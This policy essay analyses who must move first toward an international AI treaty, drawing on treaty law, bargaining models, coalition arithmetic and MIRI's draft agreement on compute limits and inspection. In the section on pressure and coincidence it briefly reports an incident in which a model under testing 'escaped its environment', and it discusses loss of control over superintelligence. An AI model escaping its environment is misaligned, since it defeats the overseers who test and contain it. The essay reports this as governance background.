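# Smaller countries, the United States, China and an AI treaty: who has to move first

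## Why each side waits for the other

A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would commit governments to common rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some proposals include shared safety tests and outside inspection. Others would forbid superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, until developers can show they know how to control it. No treaty yet limits frontier development, and most of the governments that call most openly for international control do not have companies that build these models. The leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland published in September 2026, but neither the United States nor China signed it.

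The United States and China are the superpowers of AI. Middle powers, such as Germany, Japan, Canada and South Korea, cannot match them but have enough wealth, technology or diplomatic standing to influence them, especially together. Whether such states can push the superpowers into an agreement or have to wait for one is an old question in arms control that now applies to AI.

### The deadlock

Middle powers have votes, markets and some valuable industries, but little frontier AI. Of the computing power for AI added worldwide since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates that draws on customs records. Leading models are even more concentrated in the two countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the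 United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Epoch AI's staff decide by hand which models are notable, so the list is incomplete and grows as they add more. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a later count from South Korea's science ministry of 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean.

Money will not close the gap soon. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. The European Union's tender for large AI computing centres, which opened in July 2026, offers up to €10 billion of public money.

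A treaty without the United States and China would therefore bind many governments but few developers. It could still regulate what companies sell in member countries, as the European Union's AI Act already does to some extent. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the economist Alicia García Herrero (2026) is skeptical of this approach, writing that "rules without leverage are not governance."

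Joining such a treaty also carries risks. According to Brookings, a US export-control directive in June 2026 required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. A state that depends on American models has good reason to hesitate before joining a coalition that Washington dislikes, especially if it expects the coalition to change nothing.

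The United States and China each hesitate because of the other. When asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, President Donald Trump said the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press story *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). By November he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). The worry about falling behind has some basis. Although the United States has more computing power, the best American model led its closest Chinese rival by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

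China's reasons for waiting are different. García Herrero argues that a slowdown binding both countries would preserve the American lead just as China's faster growth in electricity supply begins to make a difference. American advocates of restraint have done little to ease that suspicion. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in an essay, he also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and asked for continued limits on chip sales to China, as The News International reported in *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded to the calls for a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

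The two countries may not think they are in the same race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that it could goad Beijing into one. If that is right, China is less afraid of losing a race than unwilling to accept limits on its AI while it is behind. That objection might be easier to negotiate over, but it would still stop China from signing an American draft as it stands.

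The superpowers also cannot settle the matter alone for ever. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from late 2025, but they imply that the smaller states, which can do little at the start, matter a good deal later.

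### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The middle powers cannot outvote the superpowers, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules, and its own history is a fair example of how a treaty is made. The UN General Assembly called a conference through resolutions of 1966 and 1967. Delegates negotiated in Vienna over two sessions, adopted the text on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day. The Convention entered into force, and so began to bind its parties, only on 27 January 1980.

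A treaty begins with a struggle over the agenda, in which somebody has to persuade enough governments that a subject deserves negotiation. Negotiation then produces a text, which states usually sign next. Where a treaty requires ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts it as binding, signing shows only that a state is willing to continue, as the International Atomic Energy Agency explains in its *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. In the meantime, the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification often depends on domestic politics. An American president, for example, needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A state that did not sign can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

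Treaties usually enter into force only after a set number of states ratify them. Some also name particular states that must join first. Both rules are minimum participation clauses, and choosing between them is awkward for an AI treaty. Requiring American and Chinese ratification would protect the other members from accepting limits that achieve nothing, but it would let either superpower block the treaty from taking effect. Without that requirement, the treaty could take effect early, but without the main developers.

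Under Article 34 of the Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it (a "third State") without that state's consent. A treaty rule can become customary international law, which binds states generally, but that takes wide and consistent practice, and the practice of the two countries that build most frontier AI would weigh heavily in any judgement of whether that had happened. Members can, however, change their own conduct towards the outsider, for instance by refusing to trade in certain goods or withholding technical help. The outsider remains legally free to stay out, but doing so may leave it worse off.

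### Three answers

*Pressure first* is the view that a coalition of smaller states must act before the superpowers will agree to a treaty. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an ambitious version that does not assume any early cooperation from the superpowers. It argues that a middle power that can neither compete in the AI race nor stop it alone can only ally itself with one superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. The paper proposes that middle powers instead form a coalition and restrict trade in AI with non-members. Each new member would make it costlier to stay outside, until a superpower could gain more by joining than by continuing to race. Milder versions rely on diplomacy and public opinion instead of penalties.

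The argument is weakest on timing, as the proposal acknowledges. A government convinced that superintelligence is within reach might accept almost any temporary loss to build it, so economic pressure could fail when the danger is greatest.

*Deal first* is the view, held by Scher and colleagues, that the superpowers must agree before a wider treaty can matter. Their draft puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition and makes them the first members of its governing council, partly because an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve each change. They expect the two countries' combined influence to bring in nearly all the others, with benefits for joining and sanctions if necessary. Their account of what would follow a deal is persuasive, but their account of how the superpowers would reach one is less convincing, and they accept that the political will does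 not yet exist. Before meeting President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and described China's position as the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

The two plans differ on who starts, but they are closer than their labels suggest. The middle-power proposal recommends the verification articles of the Institute's draft, which set out how parties check on one another.

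*Alternation* is the view that each step by one side makes the other side's next step easier. For example, smaller states might raise an issue and develop methods of inspection. The superpowers, with less technical work left to do and some public expectation to meet, might then agree on a narrow limit. That limit would make a wider treaty worth joining, and the states being asked to join could demand something in return. The view is attractive because neither side has to do everything before the other starts. The risk is that almost any diplomatic history contains moves by both sides, and someone can arrange them afterwards into such a sequence. Alternation explains the outcome only if each step changed the next one.

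Much also depends on whether the superpowers would stop racing if they trusted each other or would race regardless, a question for bargaining models. Past treaties offer a different kind of test, because each of the three answers implies a different pattern. If pressure from smaller states has to come first, the great powers should have moved towards a coalition's demands after it formed. If a deal between the great powers has to come first, their talks should have followed the state of their own relations and the technology, with smaller states joining afterwards regardless of their earlier demands. If the two alternate, each side should have influenced the other.

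### Four questions for every case

Asking whether pressure "worked" lumps together several kinds of influence, so it helps to put four narrower questions to each treaty:

1. Did smaller states put the matter on the agenda?
2. Did they bring the superpowers' agreement forward in time?
3. Did they change its terms?
4. Did they affect who joined later?

For treaties of the Cold War, the superpowers in these questions are the United States and the Soviet Union.

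Smaller states may influence the agenda, timing or terms of a treaty without influencing the other two. They may raise a subject years before anyone else without changing the date of the eventual deal, or have no effect on the date but win a clause that leads dozens of hesitant governments to join. Influence on the agenda is the easiest to establish because speeches and resolutions are dated, but it is weak evidence that pressure from smaller states has to come first, since a subject can sit on an agenda for decades. Timing bears most directly on who has to move first, but it is the hardest to settle because it requires estimating when the superpowers would have agreed if nobody had pressed them.

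### Telling pressure from coincidence

An agreement can follow a campaign without being caused by it. In September 2026, in the same week as the smaller states' call, the Trump–Xi summit produced what García Herrero describes as an "incident line" for AI emergencies. The order of events is consistent with the call having influenced the summit, but The News International had reported a week before the call that AI governance was likely to be on the summit's agenda. Both the call and the summit also followed an incident in which, as García Herrero puts it, a model under testing "escaped its environment", which could have alarmed Helsinki and Beijing independently. She judges that the call "fell on deaf ears" at the summit.

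The most common mistake in judging whether pressure from smaller states led to a treaty is to overlook a shared cause. An accident or a new technical capability can prompt smaller states and superpowers to act at the same time. Influence may also run the other way, since governments sometimes demand a treaty because they have noticed that the great powers are already close to one and want a say in it or some of the credit. Failed campaigns also leave fewer histories behind, so a collection of famous treaties will make pressure look more effective than it is.

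Three kinds of evidence can be more useful. The most direct is records of decisions, such as minutes, memoranda and cables, that show leaders weighing other states' demands before they changed course. Private records count for more than speeches, because leaders have good reason to say publicly that they listened to appeals from abroad. But even private records are partial, and officials may mention foreign opinion to support a choice they had already made for other reasons.

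Historians have good evidence that a group of states changed a treaty's terms when they can trace a concession to the group's demand. In such cases, a superpower rejects a provision, the group makes its support conditional on that provision, and a later draft includes it. This sequence can establish the group's effect on the terms quite firmly, but not whether there would have been a treaty on the same date anyway, with different wording.

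Comparing similar cases helps with that last problem. If the same superpowers reached agreement over a similar weapon at about the same time without outside pressure, then pressure was not necessary, though it may still have hastened the other deal. If they agreed only where there was pressure, the argument that it mattered is stronger. No two weapons or decades match exactly, so a comparison is most convincing when the records support the same conclusion. Most internal records on AI from 2025 and 2026 are still closed, so a firm answer about cause has to come from older treaties whose archives are open.

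## What bargaining models say about the order of moves

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its models usually begin with payoffs, numbers for how much each side values each possible outcome. Nobody can measure how much a government would mind losing an AI race, so these models cannot forecast whether the United States and China will sign a treaty. They are more useful for estimating how much pressure smaller states would need to apply before either superpower changed its mind, and when that pressure would make matters worse.

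### Two superpowers and a penalty

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to restrain frontier AI development or to race. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both restrain development and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets −2. In the table, the American payoff comes first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
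| **United States races** | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

These invented payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. If China restrains itself, the United States gets 4 from racing and 3 from restraint. If China races, the United States gets 1 from racing and −2 from restraint. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each instead of 3.

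Suppose a coalition of smaller states imposes a penalty, c, on any superpower that races, perhaps through tariffs or by withholding supplies. Racing alone is then worth 4 − c and racing together 1 − c, while the payoffs for restraint stay the same. A superpower that expects its rival to show restraint gets 3 from restraint and 4 − c from racing, so it prefers restraint if c is above 1. If it expects its rival to race, it gets −2 from restraint and 1 − c from racing, so it prefers restraint only if c is above 3.

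If c is below 1, the two superpowers remain in a prisoner's dilemma. They still race, and the coalition has only made both of them poorer. If c is above 3, restraint is best whatever the other side does, so neither needs to trust the other. Between 1 and 3 they are in an assurance game, in which each side will restrain itself if it trusts the other to do so, and race if it does not. Either mutual restraint or a mutual race would last, because neither side would gain by changing course alone.

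Pressure between 1 and 3 therefore helps, but the superpowers still have to coordinate. A superpower does better by restraining itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above (3 − c)/2. It has to be more than 90% sure when c is 1.2, more than 50% sure when c is 2, and more than 10% sure when c is 2.8. Outside pressure can make up for some of the trust the two governments lack, and if that pressure is weak, good inspection can compensate.

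A penalty in this range also changes what happens if one superpower goes first. Without it, a superpower that visibly restrained itself would get −2, because its rival would respond by racing. With a penalty of 2, the rival would get 3 by restraining itself too and 2 by racing, so it would restrain itself. Either superpower could then go first, provided the other could see its restraint and expected it to last. This is the best argument for alternation in these models, since smaller states would only have to make it safer for one superpower to go first.

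This assumes that the coalition can detect racing and will carry out its threat. The penalty must also be large compared with the prize. If a government believed that winning alone was worth 40 instead of 4, the penalty c would have to exceed 37 for restraint to be the better choice, even if its rival showed restraint.

### When only one side pays

A coalition whose members trade more with one superpower than with the other will hurt one more than the other. Let c, the penalty for racing, be 4 for the United States and 0 for China. If China restrains, the United States now gets 0 from racing and 3 from restraint. If China races, the United States gets −3 from racing and −2 from restraint, so it restrains in either case. China faces no penalty, so it races and gets 4. The United States ends with −2, three points worse than the 1 it got from the mutual race before the coalition formed.

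American officials would anticipate this. They would have reason to give up as much as three points to break up the coalition, by threatening its members or finding other suppliers, and they could fairly complain that it was helping China. A weaker one-sided penalty would not be much better. If c were 2 for the United States and 0 for China, both would still race, and the United States would be two points worse off.

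But the two costs do not have to be equal. Once a cost above 3 has led the United States to choose restraint, China gets 3 from restraint and 4 − c from racing, so a cost just above 1 is enough to make it choose restraint too. A coalition with great leverage over one superpower and modest leverage over the other could get both to choose restraint and receive 3 each, but if it has no leverage over the second, its leverage over the first does harm.

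The coalition could also promise to lift the penalty on one superpower whenever the other raced. The United States would then not risk restraining itself alone, and might resist the coalition less. But if China still faced no penalty for racing, both would race as before.

### Whether the race is worth winning

The example assumes that racing alone is the best outcome for either superpower, which Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute in *The Manhattan Trap*. They are responding to calls for an American crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The case for such a programme assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

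Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing irrational. A rival that expected permanent defeat might attack before the project was finished. A system able to overwhelm a superpower's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, perhaps more than a democracy could survive. If those dangers make winning alone worth less than mutual restraint, the superpowers are in an assurance game already, with c at zero. (Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma.)

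In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On the usual reading, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text makes the intended game clear. With these numbers, a state should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how the race could happen anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. The United States will then build superintelligence, although it would much prefer that nobody did. Restraint depends on lowering the 20% figure, and verification does that more directly than a tariff. Katzke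 and Futerman think that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. By the same reasoning, trade penalties from smaller states would be too small to matter, and those states would do better to help with inspection.

The argument works well against someone who holds both assumptions. But which game the superpowers are in depends on what their leaders believe. A president who expects the military advantage and discounts the dangers still faces a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" fits that game better than the one the argument assumes.

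Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, ask when a state would keep to an agreement and when it would join one. The guarantees would come from AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove what the chip had done or block forbidden uses. Their model sets the value of a working agreement at 1, and the value of either defeat or catastrophe at 0. If W is the value of winning the race, r the risk that the race ends in catastrophe and q the cheating state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, a state keeps to the agreement when

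W × (1 − r) × q < 1.

In their example, W is 1.5 and r is 10%, so cheating is worthwhile only for a state with a better than 74% chance of winning. Quick detection would limit a cheating state's head start and keep its chances closer to even, so they think chips of this kind could make an agreement stable.

Joining is harder, because one country may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might sign, given plausible values. But with the values in their example, the leader would not sign, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it and the agreement only 1. For it to sign, the risk of catastrophe would have to rise above about 17%, or the value of winning fall below about 1.39.

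They propose that the country that is behind could offer concessions to make up the difference. The arithmetic is the same whoever makes the concessions, so smaller states could contribute market access or investment, for example. In this example they would need to add only slightly more than 0.08, but if winning were worth 2, they would need to add more than 0.44, nearly half the value of the agreement.

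The model probably makes agreement look somewhat too easy. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which discourages racing. But Aarne and Petrie accept that most states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI.

### How many states a coalition needs

Smaller states face a bargaining problem among themselves before they can press anyone else. Suppose a superpower's retaliation does 20 units of harm, shared equally among the coalition's n members, and membership is worth 2 units to each. A member then gains 2 − 20/n, which is a loss of 2 in a coalition of five and a gain of 1.5 in a coalition of 40. Members gain only if there are more than ten of them, so ten is the critical mass, the number beyond which the next state gains by joining.

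A government might support the coalition's aims and still have good reason to stay out while the coalition is small. If every government reasons this way, the coalition never forms, even though all its members would have been glad of it once it existed. A minimum participation clause can help, because it lets governments sign without having to act until an eleventh government joins. The clause protects them only if the superpower also waits and does not punish the early signatories.

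*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) applies a similar model to American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. Each NATO member decides whether to help resist the alliance's strongest state. As others join, its share of the burden falls and the embarrassment of standing aside grows, so there are again two stable outcomes, in which either the members resist together or nobody does. Adl and Williams interpret Denmark's commitment of 42 billion kroner to Arctic and North Atlantic defence as an attempt to reduce the number of other allies needed. These formulas describe how governments might weigh their choices, without measuring how any government did. Still, the case closely resembles that of an AI coalition, because many of the states that might want to restrain the United States also depend on it for protection.

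Besides retaliating, the superpower could offer each member 1 to leave. Members would then stay only if 2 − 20/n is greater than 1, so the coalition would need more than 20 members. An offer of 1.5 would raise the requirement to more than 40, and an offer of 2 would defeat a coalition of any size.

A superpower can break up a coalition by paying only some of its members. In a coalition of 15, each member gains about 0.67 by staying, so it would accept 1 to leave. The superpower has to pay only six of them, because the remaining nine would then each bear a cost of about 2.2 for a membership worth 2, and would leave without payment. Larger offers to a few members can also break a coalition that would have refused a small offer to all. In a coalition of 25, each member gains 1.2 by staying and would refuse an offer of 1. If the superpower offers 1.25 to six of them, they leave, and the other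 19 would then accept 1.

*First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) notes that economists such as Ilya Segal and Eyal Winter have studied how unequal offers can defeat a group in this way. The paper models a different way to divide opponents, in which a state stays out of a fight because it is unsure whether it will be the next target. An aggressor attacks one of two states. Both would be better off resisting together than surrendering, but a state that resisted alone would be worse off than if it surrendered. If the dispute seems to concern only the state under attack, the other stays out and the first surrenders.

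Unexpectedly, they find that making an attack more costly can make it easier to divide the other states, because onlookers assume that an aggressor who accepts such a high cost must have a special reason for attacking. In one example, the chance of an attack jumps from zero to about 94% once the cost is high enough that the second state becomes willing to stand aside. The AI parallel would be a superpower that punished one coalition member over an apparently unrelated dispute and left the others hoping it would stop there.

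Che and colleagues find that a treaty can prevent this if it penalises members that refuse to help one another. In the worked example, a penalty of 1 for leaving would cancel an offer of 1 and bring the critical mass back to ten. A separate treaty between the aggressor and one of its possible targets has the opposite effect, because it reassures that state and isolates the other. A superpower's promise of uninterrupted chip supplies to one member might have a similar effect.

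The benefit of having more states join depends heavily on the assumption that retaliation reduces members' payoffs by 20 in total, however many join. That is reasonable for a trade war, since a superpower hurts itself more with each partner it shuts out. It is less reasonable for access to AI, because a single order like the June 2026 directive to Anthropic can shut out every country at once. If retaliation instead reduced each member's payoff by 3, however many joined, no state would ever gain by joining.

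### Small groups and large clubs

Theorists disagree about whether cooperation should start with a few states or with many. Thomas Schelling (1978), in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, asked how many people must cooperate for those cooperating to do better than if nobody did, even when everyone else takes advantage of them. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, took a similar approach to relations between states. Snidal objected that hegemonic stability theory, which holds that cooperation depends on one dominant power, wrongly rules out collective action by several states. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation could survive a dominant power's decline, but they thought Snidal's reasoning was unsound and built another model to support the conclusion.

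For AI, the smallest group that can gain by restraining frontier development is the two superpowers, at least until other developers catch up. The smallest group that can gain by pressing the superpowers is eleven smaller states in the worked example. Two governments are easier to assemble than eleven if both are willing, so in that case Schelling's question favours a superpower deal first. It gives little guidance if either is unwilling.

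*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) explains why small groups tend to stay small. Because membership is voluntary, a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member can gain by leaving and the others must want to carry out any threatened punishment. In one example, each of five countries can give up 4 to produce a benefit of 3 for every country, itself included. One country acting alone loses 1. If two act together, they gain 2 each, while the other three gain 6 each without giving up anything. A third country would get only 5 by joining, so it stays out, and the treaty stops at two members even though all five would be better off if they all joined.

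Barrett also shows that two countries can always sustain full cooperation if they deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future. A country that cheats has to make amends by cooperating for a while as the other cheats. With three countries this may fail, because the two that should punish the cheater might prefer to forgive it and carry on cooperating. This supports the United States and China making a deal first, but only if they will always have to deal with each other again. If one of them could win the race to superintelligence for good, the other would have no chance to punish it afterwards.

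*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposes trade penalties to deter free-riding. Members of the club agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 countries and regions. With no tariff, none of them joined. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a ton, a 5% tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100 a ton, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, because cutting emissions cost them more than the penalty did.

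One calculation seems to support applying pressure first. If all the other high-income countries were members and the carbon price were $25, joining a club without tariffs would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out. Across all the combinations with a tariff, the United States joined in 70% of cases and China in 63%, compared with 83% for the European Union.

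Those figures assume that outsiders never retaliate, which no AI coalition could assume. Without retaliation, imposing the tariff is profitable in itself. The United States would gain $23 billion a year from a 2% tariff even as the club's only member. The club in the model therefore needs no critical mass, and groups of countries can also join or leave together. Nordhaus considers two ways a real club might begin, a grand conference or a small group that invites others, and does not choose between them.

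Nordhaus also excludes payments between countries because they would make every coalition unstable, which matters for any attempt to buy off members. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. A similar offer can upset any other division. The results at $100 a ton are probably the closest match to a halt on superintelligence, where the sacrifice would be very large and a government would count it in security as well as money.

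Iverson (2024) adds a second tier to the club. Countries in this tier must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. The stable first tier consists of the United States and the European Union, and the club achieves about a third of the ideal reduction in emissions. Because the United States helps lead the club from the start, the model shows what a willing superpower could do with partners but not how those partners could persuade it to join.

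In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1998) recommend starting with the few states that want deep commitments and admitting others as they become willing to accept them. If every state joins at the start, the most reluctant governments can weaken the terms. In an earlier paper, which Barrett discusses, they argued that states comply with most treaties mainly because the treaties require so little of them. However, many of the states that most want strict limits on AI have no frontier development to limit. A small, deep agreement among them would set a standard but restrain no one, unless it also gave them some leverage over states outside it.

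Thomas Hale (2020), in *Catalytic Cooperation*, is more optimistic about starting with whoever is willing, even if their first commitments are modest. Early action can make later action cheaper and change the politics of countries that have not yet joined, as cheaper solar panels have done for climate policy. This depends on each step making the next one easier. That is quite likely for inspection, because the superpowers could use methods that a few smaller states had already developed and tested. It is less likely for restraint itself, since a developer that stops may leave its rivals with more to gain by continuing.

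## Two designs for an AI agreement and the leverage they need

Two published plans try to solve these bargaining problems with treaty clauses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) plan begins with a deal between the United States and China. The middle-power proposal begins with a coalition that needs neither country at first, then tries to make both join. Both plans would halt work towards superintelligence, and they could use the same inspection rules. They differ mainly in who makes the decisions and what would get a reluctant superpower to sign.

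### A council of two

MIRI's draft agreement, published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, has fifteen articles, most of them accompanied by a commentary and arms-control precedents. Members would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

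An Executive Council governs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. They set policy, fund the budget and appoint the director-general of a technical body that does the daily work. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

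A small Council makes changes easier and fits Scher and colleagues' view that decisions should reflect who holds power over AI. No agreement would work without both the United States and China, and each would insist on judging for itself whether the other had cheated. Other states could win seats later if they had "specific leverage over AI development", as the Netherlands or South Korea might.

Ordinary members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect once the Council's members agreed on it. A state that joined would therefore be accepting future rules it could not block. To leave, it would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. For South Korea, that would mean giving up much of its most valuable industry. States with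 leverage would do well to use it before signing.

The consensus rule would also let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. A member that suspects a secret project can request a challenge inspection, and the country concerned must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, but that decision requires consensus. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries' intelligence agencies everything the technical body learns. Between the superpowers, the agreement would therefore rest on each side's ability to watch the other and threaten to resume the race, while the Council's formal powers would work much better against other countries.

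### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft bans new training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. Further training of existing models has a lower cap of 10²³. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have covered it. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit by the middle of that year.

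A limit of this kind would become less effective over time if it were the only restriction. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' improvements cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The draft therefore also restricts research, including work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the limits last.

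Members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could complete 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

Finding the chips may be the hardest part. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s from its size and power use. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Enforcing a limit of 16 would depend heavily on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

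At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work to check the operator's description of it. Slower cables between chips would also help, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Checking finished models is harder than checking for new training, and Scher and colleagues warn that it will become harder still as models become able to do AI research.

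Even if this worked technically, governments might not accept so much monitoring. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises this doubt about any such ban. To reassure governments, the draft allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. That would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would also give each side an obvious place to suspect the other of cheating.

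Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They sketch a possible route that starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. The two governments then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. They negotiate limits only in the third stage. Other interested governments can join the conversation from the start, but the superpowers make every main move.

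### States outside MIRI's agreement

The draft gives outsiders strong reasons to join. Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make those chips, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent computing power in members' data centres, monitored by inspectors, but members could end that too.

If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could escalate from sanctions to cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Members agree in advance not to treat such actions as aggression, but an outsider that has not agreed to this might well retaliate.

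Critics object that a halt cannot work unless every country joins, because developers would continue wherever it did not apply. MIRI replies in a separate essay that control of the chips matters more than universal membership. American companies design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which etch the circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. A country outside the halt that was cut off from this supply chain could keep using its existing chips, but they would gradually wear out and become obsolete.

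MIRI accepts that countries outside the agreement could still do damage. A few leading researchers might move to those countries and take rare skills with them, so members would forbid their own citizens and companies to assist banned research anywhere in the world. Companies in member countries would also lobby against rules that their foreign competitors did not face. Monitoring outsiders would cost money, which would burden small countries most. MIRI expects the United States and China to do much of this monitoring early on, so that others could join more cheaply later.

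This reply is convincing for the coalition MIRI has in mind, which includes the United States, China and their close allies. MIRI considers it vital that every country with a very large stock of AI chips join. Only countries with few chips could be left out, so its argument does little to support a coalition without either superpower.

### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

The usual alternative for a middle power is to side with one superpower, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager" in the middle-power proposal. It succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of what it builds, avoids a major war on the way and treats its ally well afterwards. If, for illustration, the chances of these were 60%, 80%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier conditions had been met, the wager would succeed about 27% of the time. The ally could do little to improve most of those odds.

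A coalition is not necessarily the better choice, because it might fail too. Its members would then face the winner as former opponents instead of loyal allies.

Governments could sign the proposed agreement at any time, but it would take effect only once the signatories represented at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. This minimum participation clause addresses the critical-mass problem.

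Once the agreement was in force, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The agreement would also draw red lines for AI research, with a set response to each breach. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. Members would impose each penalty together, so that a superpower could predict the response and would have to spread its retaliation across the whole group.

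Force is at the top of the scale. Members would regard the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence against it. MIRI's draft makes a similar claim under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Both claims stretch the Charter, since Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI model is not an attack in any ordinary sense. MIRI's coalition would at least be strong enough militarily to carry out its threat against most countries, whereas the middle powers would be threatening two nuclear-armed superpowers.

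The trade measures have better precedents, including the controls that support the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that controls aimed at particular states could undermine the legitimacy of export controls in general. The coalition's rules would be easier to defend than a boycott of two named countries because they would apply to every non-member.

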